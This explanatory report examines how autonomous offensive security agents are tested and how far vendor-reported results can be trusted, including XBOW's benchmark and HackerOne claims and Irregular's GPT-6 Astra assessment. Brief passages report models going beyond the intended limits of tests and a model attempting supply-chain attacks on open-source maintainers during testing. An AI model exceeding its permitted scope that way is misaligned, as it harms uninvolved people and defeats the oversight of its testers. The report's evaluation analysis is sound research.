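# Independent Evaluation of Autonomous Offensive Security Agents and the Reliability of Vendor-Reported Results

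## What an autonomous offensive security agent is and how it is tested

An autonomous offensive security agent is an AI system that looks for weaknesses in software and networks and tries to exploit them with little or no human help. It plans a step, carries it out with security tools, and uses the result to plan the next. Companies sell these agents to organisations that want to test their own defences. Universities and government institutes build or run them to learn what AI models can do. Most published performance figures come from the companies that build or sell the agents.

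The idea of an autonomous offensive security agent is older than today's language models. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge as one forerunner. In that contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs found and exploited flaws by themselves. Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, came later and multiplied quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 2 papers on the subject from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

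### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the people who look for them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen official definitions, and most of them cover procedures and internal controls as well as program code. An unchanged factory password is a vulnerability, just as a programming error is. An exploit is the code, data or series of commands that uses a vulnerability. According to *Exploit*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body IEEE, a vulnerability exists in theory, and an exploit turns it into an attack.

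In a penetration test, an organisation authorises someone to try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this to a health check at the doctor's. The phases listed by He and colleagues are finding out what is on the network, scanning it for weak points, exploiting one, gaining higher privileges, moving on to other machines and writing the report. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, most tests involve looking for sets of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would.

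In a bug bounty, an organisation publishes rules about which systems outsiders may examine and pays for valid reports. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends the method to federal agencies as a way to learn of flaws before adversaries use them. Platforms such as HackerOne host many organisations' programmes and rank the participants. A penetration tester has to cover the system that the client names, but a bounty hunter can choose among thousands of targets and skip whatever looks difficult, so a count of bounty reports is weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone searched.

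Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains the difference in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Discovery might involve reading through a large body of code for a line that could corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development starts from a known flaw and involves finding an input that corrupts the memory precisely enough to crash the program or make it run the attacker's code. An attacker needs both abilities, but a model can improve at one without improving as much at the other. Epoch AI concluded from the public evidence that Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was a major advance in exploit development, but it could not tell how large an advance the model was in discovery.

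Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and found that they mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits. Several give the agent a description of the flaw at the start, so a high score on them is no evidence that the agent could have found the flaw unaided. An agent that can write exploits can, however, weed out some of its own false alarms when it searches for flaws, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

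Some evaluators give more points for exploiting a flaw than for confirming that it exists. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professionals test a university's network, and rated each finding for how hard it was to detect (D) and to exploit (E). For technical complexity, participants received D + E points if they exploited the flaw and D − 0.2E if they only confirmed it. A flaw rated 5 on both scales would therefore earn 10 points if exploited and 4 if only confirmed. Oddly, among flaws that are equally hard to detect, a participant who stops at confirmation scores less for the ones that are harder to exploit. Lin and colleagues then added between 1 and 8 points for the flaw's severity.

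### Model, scaffold and product

The language model is the core of an agent but, as Xu and colleagues point out, not all of it. The rest is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, and proposes an action, such as scanning a network. The scaffold performs the action and returns the output. The model uses that output to propose the next action, and the loop continues until the model reaches the goal, stops trying or uses up its budget.

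PentestGPT, an early system, automated only half of this loop. It reasoned about what to try next, but a person had to type the commands and relay the results. A conventional vulnerability scanner runs without help but doesn't reason about what to try next. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) contrasts such a scanner, which crawls a website and flags whatever matches known signatures, with an agent, which can pick out the parts that look promising and write its own test for them.

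Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Reports of results often don't make this clear, and use "the AI" for quite different systems.

Sometimes "the AI" is a bare model in a simple scaffold, a set-up testers choose when they want to learn about the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, models attack a simulated company network using a standard loop of reasoning and acting and the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing.

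Other evaluations test a research agent whose scaffold is itself new. ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built for their study, has a supervisor that hands tasks to helper agents, a component that writes instructions for each helper, and another that checks whether a reported flaw is relevant and reproducible. It also summarises its progress, clears its working memory and resumes, which let it run for 16 hours. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, reported that it was finished after less than 20 minutes on the same network. Lin and colleagues released the ARTEMIS code and named the models inside it, so readers can tell what they tested.

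A commercial product can keep its name while its underlying models change, so a figure for it needs a date and preferably a list of models. XBOW, a start-up whose penetration testing agent has the same name, runs other companies' models inside its own proprietary scaffold. In August 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that the pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79% when the company replaced a mixture of Anthropic and Google models with OpenAI's GPT-5. By April 2026, *GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026) described the system as "model-agnostic by design", with different models for different parts of the job. In June, *The Most Efficient Vulnerability Discovery Model We’ve Ever Tested* (XBOW, 2026) announced that GPT-5.5 was now part of the platform. The product kept its name throughout. XBOW publicised these changes,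 but a vendor can also change a model without notice.

De Moor and Ziegler argue that the scaffold can be decisive. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 performed about as well as its predecessor o3 on security puzzles and could not complete any simulated network attack unaided. Inside XBOW's product, the same model roughly doubled the number of targets hacked in a fixed time. Both results can be true, but they do not isolate the scaffold's effect, because the two companies used different tasks and compared GPT-5 with different earlier models. XBOW also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the scaffold.

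Lin and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, since they ran GPT-5 in several scaffolds on one network. It scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold. With a mixture of other models in place of GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 95.2. On a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference they attribute to chance. Their explanation is that ARTEMIS improves planning over a long job but adds nothing to the model's knowledge of security, so it helps little on short puzzles. Each ARTEMIS score on the live network comes from a single trial, so the exact sizes of those gaps deserve little weight. Still, it seems that GPT-5's hacking ability can only be described for a particular scaffold and task.

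### The main forms of test

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, in which the agent must exploit a deliberate weakness to recover a hidden string of text, called the flag. Cybench, a widely used collection, has 40 such puzzles from four competitions.

Other tests use known flaws in real software. The evaluator asks the agent to trigger or exploit the flaw in a version from before the repair. CyberGym has 1,507 such tasks and counts a crash as a success only if the repaired version does not also crash.

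A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where the agent must link many steps into one attack. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network mentioned above, the attack has 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, and ends with the theft of data from an internal database.

On a live network, the agent encounters systems that people are using. Lin and colleagues obtained permission to test a university network of about 8,000 machines. A researcher watched the agents at all times while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network, because a large scan alone can slow down services that people depend on.

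Bug bounty programmes can also be used to test agents. XBOW, for example, entered its agent on HackerOne, where the owners of the target systems decide which reports are valid. The more realistic a test is, the less the evaluator usually knows about which flaws exist.

### What "autonomous" can mean

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, a June 2025 post about the company's climb up the HackerOne rankings, says the product is "fully autonomous" and "requires no human input". The same post describes a good deal of work by staff, who sorted through some of the bounty programmes' rules by hand, built a separate system to pick out promising targets, and reviewed the reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

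These statements are consistent if "no human input" refers only to the time between the start of a run and its report. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, explained it that way in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* He said that a person supplies a web address, perhaps with login details, and the system then works alone. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival bounty platform Bugcrowd, told the same reporter that XBOW was "autonomous within the scope you set for it".

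Mayoral-Vilches thinks this is too generous. He proposes a scale from 0 to 5, based on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 0 a tester has no tools, which he considers practically impossible. At Level 1 a person makes every decision and tools only execute. A Level 2 system suggests a plan for a person to carry out, as PentestGPT did. Level 3 systems run complete attacks in well-defined situations but leave validation and unusual cases to people. Level 4 systems aim to handle the whole assessment, including suggested repairs, with minimal intervention. A Level 5 system would need no people, and none existed when he wrote. He put XBOW at Levels 3 to 4 because he counts a person who can veto a report as part of the system, even if the review comes hours later. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) still places current systems at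 those levels, with human review before submission. Most AI agents outside security are not fully autonomous either, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

Mayoral-Vilches has a stake in the argument because he works for Alias Robotics, which develops a competing system, CAI. He offers CAI as his example of work towards Level 4, though he concedes that it is semi-autonomous in practice. Lin and colleagues grouped CAI with PentestGPT and left both out of their trial as insufficiently autonomous. The scale also mixes up how many kinds of work a system does with how much help it needs. An agent that found and exploited flaws without help but never proposed a repair would have no obvious place on the scale.

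To interpret a figure, it is probably more useful to ask where people stepped in. If staff choose the targets, they may choose ones that suit the agent. If they discard bad reports before anyone outside sees them, the number of real flaws stays the same, but the published error rate reflects the staff's work as well as the agent's. Engineers may also adjust the system between runs; de Moor told CyberScoop that they do so when a task takes more than 100 attempts. An agent can be supervised without being helped. The researchers who watched the agents on the university network were there to stop a session if necessary.

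### Taking a headline apart

If a company announces that its agent beats 90% of human testers, a reader still needs to know who ran the test, what the task was, which people took part, how many attempts the agent had and who judged the results.

In a study by Lin and colleagues, the agent ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten security professionals at finding flaws in one university's computer science networks. The professionals were recruited through referrals and security communities for a flat fee of $2,000, and the researchers did not claim that they were a representative sample. That result was the better of two trials, which used different models. In the other trial, ARTEMIS beat only five of the ten. Its second place in the better trial also depends on the study's scoring formula. By number of valid findings, it came third with 9, behind two people with 13 each. The team that built ARTEMIS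 created the formula, drawing on industry standards and consulting the university.

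## Who publishes the results and how independent they are

Vendors publish most of the figures about offensive security agents, largely because they can run tests that others can't. A researcher who wants to test a closed product such as XBOW's must get the company's cooperation or become a customer.

### Why vendors produce most of the figures

Outsiders can use many AI models through a public interface, but the public versions refuse some security work. For its leaderboard *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated in November 2026, BB Arena ran 31 configurations (each a model at one effort setting) against 100 web targets it had built itself. It left 11 configurations out of the ranking because safety refusals had stopped each of them on more than 10 targets. A developer can test the same model with its safeguards off and let chosen partners do so. OpenAI's *Strengthening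 our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave cybersecurity testers models both with and without safeguards.

Running a model against simple targets can be inexpensive. BB Arena spent $923 on Claude Opus 5, which led the ranking with 22 targets solved, and only $33 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 21. Realistic targets need far more equipment. Irregular, a security testing company, has built a benchmark out of real phones, databases and other systems. Its *FrontierCyber* lists what this required, including racks of devices, a way to reset each system between runs, and controlled network connections. Irregular had been working on the benchmark for six months when it published the list.

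Much of the evidence is also confidential. A company that pays for a penetration test rarely wants its weaknesses published, and describing a flaw in widely used software is dangerous until the maker has fixed it. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, reports that OpenAI's newest model found several unknown flaws in an operating system, and that OpenAI is withholding the names of affected products while some systems may still be unpatched. That is reasonable, but for now it prevents outsiders from confirming the result.

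Vendors are also more likely to publish good results than bad ones. The size of this effect is hard to measure without the unpublished results, but outsiders' tests give some idea of what a vendor might leave out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved 5 of BB Arena's targets, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for another model of the same generation, reported a score of 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. GPT-6 Sol may have stopped too early on BB Arena's targets, as it averaged about six minutes per target and its predecessor about ten. BB Arena also has an interest of its own, because it promotes similar targets to AI companies as training material.

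A higher score is always better advertising for a company that sells penetration tests. Model developers have more mixed incentives, since a high hacking score may attract security customers but is also an argument for restricting the model. They do allow some unimpressive results to be published. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, done with OpenAI, the model was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and cost about the same or slightly more per success.

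### The case for vendor data

A vendor can run its agent repeatedly on real systems that few researchers could get permission to attack. XBOW's agent may make more than 100 attempts at a task before engineers adjust it, whereas Lin and colleagues tested each version of ARTEMIS once. The vendor also has the traces of failed runs and knows which model and scaffold produced each result.

This can make vendors better at catching their own mistakes. Socket recounts that in one of OpenAI's expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to produce a working exploit. Investigators then found that the software under test lacked some of the protections in the released version, and the model took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. An outsider who saw only the first result could not have known that those protections were missing.

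Adding testers also carries a safety risk, because measuring a model's full hacking ability means lowering its safeguards, and each tester is another place where something can go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at Irregular and at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access and lowered safeguards with outside testers.

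A vendor that finds one serious flaw in a well-defended product has shown that its agent can find such a flaw, but not how often it succeeds. Irregular argues in *FrontierCyber* that a flaw found in a real system is strong evidence of capability but a poor measurement, because the result depends on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the operators and luck. To work out a success rate, a reader also needs the number of systems on which the agent failed, which usually only the vendor has.

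### Who controls a test

An evaluation is independent if the system's maker doesn't control the tasks, runs, scoring or publication. Few tests of offensive security agents meet all four conditions, and the others fall short in different ways.

XBOW controls every part of the evaluation when it reports a pass rate on its internal benchmark. On HackerOne, a programme owner's acceptance of a report is good evidence that the flaw is real, but XBOW still chooses which targets to attack and which reports to submit.

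Academics who test their own agent alongside others are only partly independent. Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, so their study is not an independent evaluation of it. They were outsiders in testing OpenAI's Codex, but their own agent was a rival in the same trial. Because the ARTEMIS code is public, another team can test the agent with its own scoring.

A state institute such as AISI has no product to sell, but it may still need the developer's goodwill to run its tests. According to OpenAI, AISI runs agents on simulated networks and had switched off the filters that normally block a model's hacking attempts, which an ordinary customer can't do.

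Evaluators outside government also often depend on developers for access. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, labels each assessment as a partnership or as having no company involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, without company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access and free model use.

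Irregular also works with developers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, resulted from work with OpenAI, and Irregular supplied the benchmarks.

Epoch AI mostly compiled public data for its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. No developer could veto its conclusions, but it depended largely on what others chose to measure and publish. This is partly why it could not tell how much the model had improved at discovering flaws.

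| Test | Who chose the tasks | Who ran the agent | Who judged success | Who could stop or edit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW's internal benchmark | XBOW | XBOW | XBOW | XBOW |
| XBOW on HackerOne | XBOW, within the programmes' rules | XBOW | Programme owners | XBOW for its announcements; HackerOne for the rankings |
| Irregular on GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Irregular | Automatic checks and Irregular's staff | Irregular, and OpenAI if its 2025 contract terms applied |
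| Lin and colleagues on ARTEMIS | The researchers, on a network the university let them test | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers |
| AISI's simulated networks | AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI, under terms that OpenAI's account leaves out |
| BB Arena | BB Arena | BB Arena | BB Arena's automatic checks | BB Arena |
| Epoch AI on Mythos Preview | Mostly the makers of existing tests | Mostly developers and other testers | Mostly the original scorers | Epoch AI |

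Of the publishers in the table that test agents directly, BB Arena is the most independent, but its targets are private. This keeps the targets out of models' training data but also prevents anyone else from checking whether they are fair. Readers need some openness about a test as well as some independence in who controls it.

### Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

FrontierCyber is the largest of the three sets of tests that Irregular used on GPT-6 Astra. Each challenge consists of a real system, an objective such as reading a protected file, and a fixed starting position. Irregular plants no flaws and does not tell the agent where to look. The agent succeeds if it recovers a value that is visible only once it reaches the objective. Before running any model, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the software's complexity and how closely security experts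 have already examined it.

Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

An outsider can see from these numbers alone that the difficulty predictions were not very good. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular expected some of this. Nobody knows the way into a system before an agent finds one, so Irregular treats each prediction as provisional, revises it after the runs, and advises readers to look at the whole suite instead of single challenges. The overall increase from 34 to 86 is therefore more informative than the split between Easy, Medium and Hard.

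The absence of any Elite success is weak evidence because the Elite band may be small. Irregular does not give the size of each band, but if its percentages are shares of challenges solved, they limit how many Elite challenges there can be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and, allowing for rounding, at most 17.5% of any band. The Easy, Medium and Hard bands must then contain at least 195 challenges in total (34 divided by 0.175), which leaves at most 31 for Elite. A model with a 5% chance of solving each Elite challenge would still fail all 31 about a fifth of the time. Irregular appropriately concludes only that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

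In Irregular's earlier assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%. In the later comparison with GPT-6 Astra, its rate was 15%. GPT-6 Astra's 38% was about two and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same set of challenges. Comparing it with the older figure would wrongly suggest a fourfold increase.

FrontierCyber uses real software, so its difficulty changes as developers fix old flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore freezes a version of the benchmark, called a snapshot, for each evaluation. It says in *FrontierCyber* that models are comparable only if they run on the same snapshot at the same time, and that evaluators should report the date with the results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company confirmed that both models ran on the same snapshot, but it did not give the run dates or say whether the models ran at the same time.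 If GPT-6 Astra ran later, some of the flaws might have become public between the runs.

The scores on Irregular's short tasks, the Atomic Challenges, also moved:

| Average success on short tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier assessment | GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 85% | 100% |
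| Avoiding detection | 56% | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower in every category in the second assessment. On avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra matches GPT-5.6 Sol's newer score but falls below the older one. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 short tasks at least once in the earlier assessment, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a revised set of tasks or a different number of attempts, but Irregular does not give one. These differences are small compared with the jump on FrontierCyber and probably do not undermine the main finding, but they suggest that a gap of four or five points between two models on the short tasks means little.

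Irregular left out most of the information needed to repeat the test. It did not name the scaffold or say how many attempts each model had at a challenge or how much each was allowed to spend. For the earlier assessment, Irregular had reported the success rate of whichever scaffold did best, which raises the score compared with picking one scaffold in advance. If it tried more scaffolds with one model than with the other, part of the difference between their scores would come from the testing.

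Outsiders also cannot inspect the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found. Irregular has reported them to the software makers and describes them only in general terms, since some may still be present in systems people use. If the makers publish repairs and credit Irregular, readers will be able to confirm those few cases, but not the total of 86. Irregular disclosed that it had switched off a protective layer in the browser that GPT-6 Astra exploited, so the exploit alone would not fully compromise an ordinary browser.

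### Who can stop or edit a report

Irregular did not state what OpenAI could review or remove before publication. In November 2025, OpenAI published contract extracts that show some of its usual terms. Testers had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. They also had to keep the contract terms and the output of unreleased models confidential. OpenAI says it checks reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and names Irregular's report on GPT-5 as one it reviewed. It offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says no payment depends on the results.

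If similar terms covered GPT-6 Astra, Irregular controlled the tasks, the runs and the scoring, but OpenAI could have blocked the report. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to change the findings, though readers might not be able to tell if it had edited the report.

OpenAI's more recent agreements address this problem more directly. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that would work inside OpenAI: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They are studying how models behave and whether safeguards work, not how well models hack, but their publication terms are a useful comparison.

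*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for the pilot run by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce has editorial control over its report and accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. It can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it plans to list the requests for access that OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

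Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes further details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

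The agreements have drawn criticism for limiting access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

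Vendors may also control when results are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers routinely give software makers such a delay, because an early announcement would help attackers. This argument is weaker when the finding is that a vendor's reported success rate was too high, because nobody can exploit that.

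On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

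Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can remove from a report even without a veto. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

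Readers of that assessment know they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. An evaluator of a hacking agent could publish the same kind of statement without naming any unpatched flaws. The evaluator would only need to say what the vendor could review, what kinds of information the vendor removed, and whether any conclusion depended on that information.

### Official testing standards

Without an agreed standard, each vendor or evaluator decides how many attempts to allow and what to report. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking advanced AI models. The Financial Times had reported that the standards might arrive that same week.

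It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline. Even if they did, a classified process might not give buyers or researchers any scores to compare. It could still help the government check what developers tell it, and keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from training models on them.

The evidence that new tests are needed also comes partly from vendors. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security testing company Armadin, said his agents had beaten every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless". Constantin took the remark from an interview with Axios. Slater may well be right, as Irregular built FrontierCyber partly because models were outgrowing older benchmarks, but Armadin and Irregular both sell services that benefit from this view.

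Voluntary rules have made more visible progress, mostly on the relationship between evaluators and developers. Anthropic says it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If evaluators of hacking agents did the same, readers would know more about who controlled a test, but they would still need the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring rules to interpret the result.

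## What a vendor's headline claims: the XBOW announcements

Headlines about security agents tend to present narrow results as broad claims. For its two best-known announcements, XBOW published enough figures for outsiders to check its wording. In August 2024, it announced that its agent had matched a top human penetration tester. In June 2025, it announced that the agent had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard.

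### The 2024 comparison with five professionals

The first claim comes from *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024). XBOW had commissioned several penetration testing firms to write 104 new web security puzzles, each with a hidden flag. XBOW gave the firms a list of the kinds of flaw to cover and left the design to them, according to Nico Waisman, the company's head of security, in *XBOW validation benchmarks* (2024).

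XBOW then hired five professionals from penetration testing firms: a principal tester, a staff tester, two senior testers and a junior one. They had 40 hours to solve as many puzzles as they could. The agent attempted the same set without human help and finished in 28 minutes. It solved 85%, the same share as the principal tester. The staff tester solved 59%, and the five testers together solved 87.5%.

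A score of 85% is about 88 puzzles and 87.5% is 91, so the other four people together added only about three puzzles to the principal tester's total. The "top human pentester" of the headline is therefore one man, Federico Muttis, who has more than 20 years of experience. The agent beat everyone else, so if Muttis had been unavailable, the vendor might have been able to claim, with the same 88 puzzles, that its agent beat every professional in the test.

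Muttis did best on the hard puzzles, with the agent second, while the agent beat all five people on both the easy and the medium ones. *Mako* (2026), a paper about a different agent, counts 45 easy, 51 medium and 8 hard puzzles in the set. Muttis and the agent solved the same number overall, so Muttis's lead on the hard puzzles must equal the agent's combined lead on the others, which is at least two puzzles. De Moor thinks the hard puzzles call for human creativity and a grasp of context. That may be true, but eight puzzles are too few to show it.

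The times are harder to compare than the scores. A person who spends 40 hours on 104 puzzles has about 23 minutes for each. The agent's 28 minutes would allow 16 seconds each if it took them one at a time, so XBOW presumably ran many copies at once. The headline speed-up therefore compares one person's working week with the elapsed time of an unknown number of parallel runs. A customer waiting for a result may care only about elapsed time, but comparing effort or cost would require the computing bill, which de Moor did not give. He also did not say which models the agent used, how many attempts it had at each puzzle, or whether XBOW's engineers had already used the puzzles to improve it.

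A puzzle with a flag also leaves out much of a tester's job. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) lists reconnaissance, agreeing the scope, writing the report, and dealing with active defences and several machines among the missing parts. Someone solving a puzzle knows in advance that a flaw exists and can stop on finding the flag. A tester working for a client doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find, and has to decide when to stop looking. False alarms have no consequence in a puzzle, but each one takes up a client's time.

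De Moor warned that the experiment took place in "a controlled setting" and promised results on real web applications next. Three months later, Waisman described the same 85% more modestly, as what an experienced tester could achieve within a week.

### What first place on HackerOne means

XBOW turned to HackerOne for those real applications. In its June 2025 announcement, it said that an autonomous penetration tester had reached "the top spot on the US leaderboard" for the first time. The meaning of that ranking depends on the leaderboard's rules.

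HackerOne ranks participants by reputation points, not earnings. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a participant gains 7 points when a programme accepts their report. An "informative" report, which the programme closes without treating it as a flaw to fix, doesn't change the score. A participant loses 5 points for a "not applicable" report, unless they close it first, and 10 for spam. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with that programme's average payment, so a small bounty from a programme that pays little can add more points than a larger one from a programme that pays well.

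These rules reward quantity as well as quality. A report with an exceptionally large bounty earns 57 points, and eight accepted reports with no bounty earn 56. Participants with very different records can therefore have the same rank. HackerOne also measures how often a participant's reports are valid (Signal) and how severe the flaws are (Impact). These measures would help distinguish such participants, but the country leaderboard does not use them.

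The population is also narrower than "hackers in the US". HackerOne's *Leaderboards* explains that participants appear on a country's board only if they have selected that country in their profile, and that each ranking covers a chosen period. XBOW's June announcement did not name the period. In August, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reported that the agent had also reached first place globally for the second quarter of 2025. A quarterly ranking orders participants by the points they gained in three months, so it favours those who were active in that quarter over those with the best long-term record.

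Other writers described the June result differently. HackerOne's co-founder, Prins, wrote in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW had topped the US leaderboard "measured by reputation", and that this showed AI could find certain types of flaw. Abdullahi (2025) went much further in *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*, published on the news site TechRepublic, calling it the first documented case of an autonomous system "outperforming human experts on a large scale". By August, Waisman considered it "decisively answered" whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one. The leaderboard can support only Prins's claim.

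### How many of the reports were valid

XBOW said in June that it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and gave the status of 1,044 of them. Programmes had resolved 130 and triaged another 303, meaning they had accepted the problem but not yet fixed it. They had marked 208 as duplicates of earlier reports and 209 as informative. There were 36 marked not applicable, most of which XBOW's staff had closed. The remaining 158 were new or awaiting review.

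The share of "valid" reports depends on what counts as valid and which reports are in the total:

| Counted as valid | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved (130) | All reports with a stated status (1,044) | 12% |
| Resolved or triaged (433) | All reports with a stated status (1,044) | 41% |
| Resolved or triaged (433) | Reports with a decision (886) | 49% |
| Resolved or triaged (433) | Reports with a decision, without duplicates (678) | 64% |
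| Resolved, triaged or duplicate (641) | Reports with a decision (886) | 72% |
| Everything except not applicable (850) | Reports with a decision (886) | 96% |

The same data could support a critic's figure of 12% or a salesperson's figure of 96%. The 12% is unfair to XBOW because real flaws can go unrepaired for a long time, and many of the triaged reports went to programmes that acknowledged the problem but took no further action. The 96% depends on the assumption that every informative report described a real flaw.

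For a company deciding whether to accept reports from such an agent, the most useful figure is probably 49%, the share of decided reports that a programme accepted as new problems. A measure of how often the agent finds real flaws should also count duplicates, because two people can find the same flaw. That share is at least 72% if all the duplicates were copies of valid reports. It could be much higher, since XBOW says many of the informative reports covered flaws that a programme's own rules excluded, such as those in other companies' software, but the published counts do not show how many.

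The share of reports accepted as valid also varied widely between programmes. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, one commenter counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Walt Disney (92%), and 3 out of 43 at AT&T (7%). Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, replied that many rejections were due to duplicates or individual programmes' policies. Even if he is right, differences this large mean that any overall percentage depends heavily on where XBOW sent its reports.

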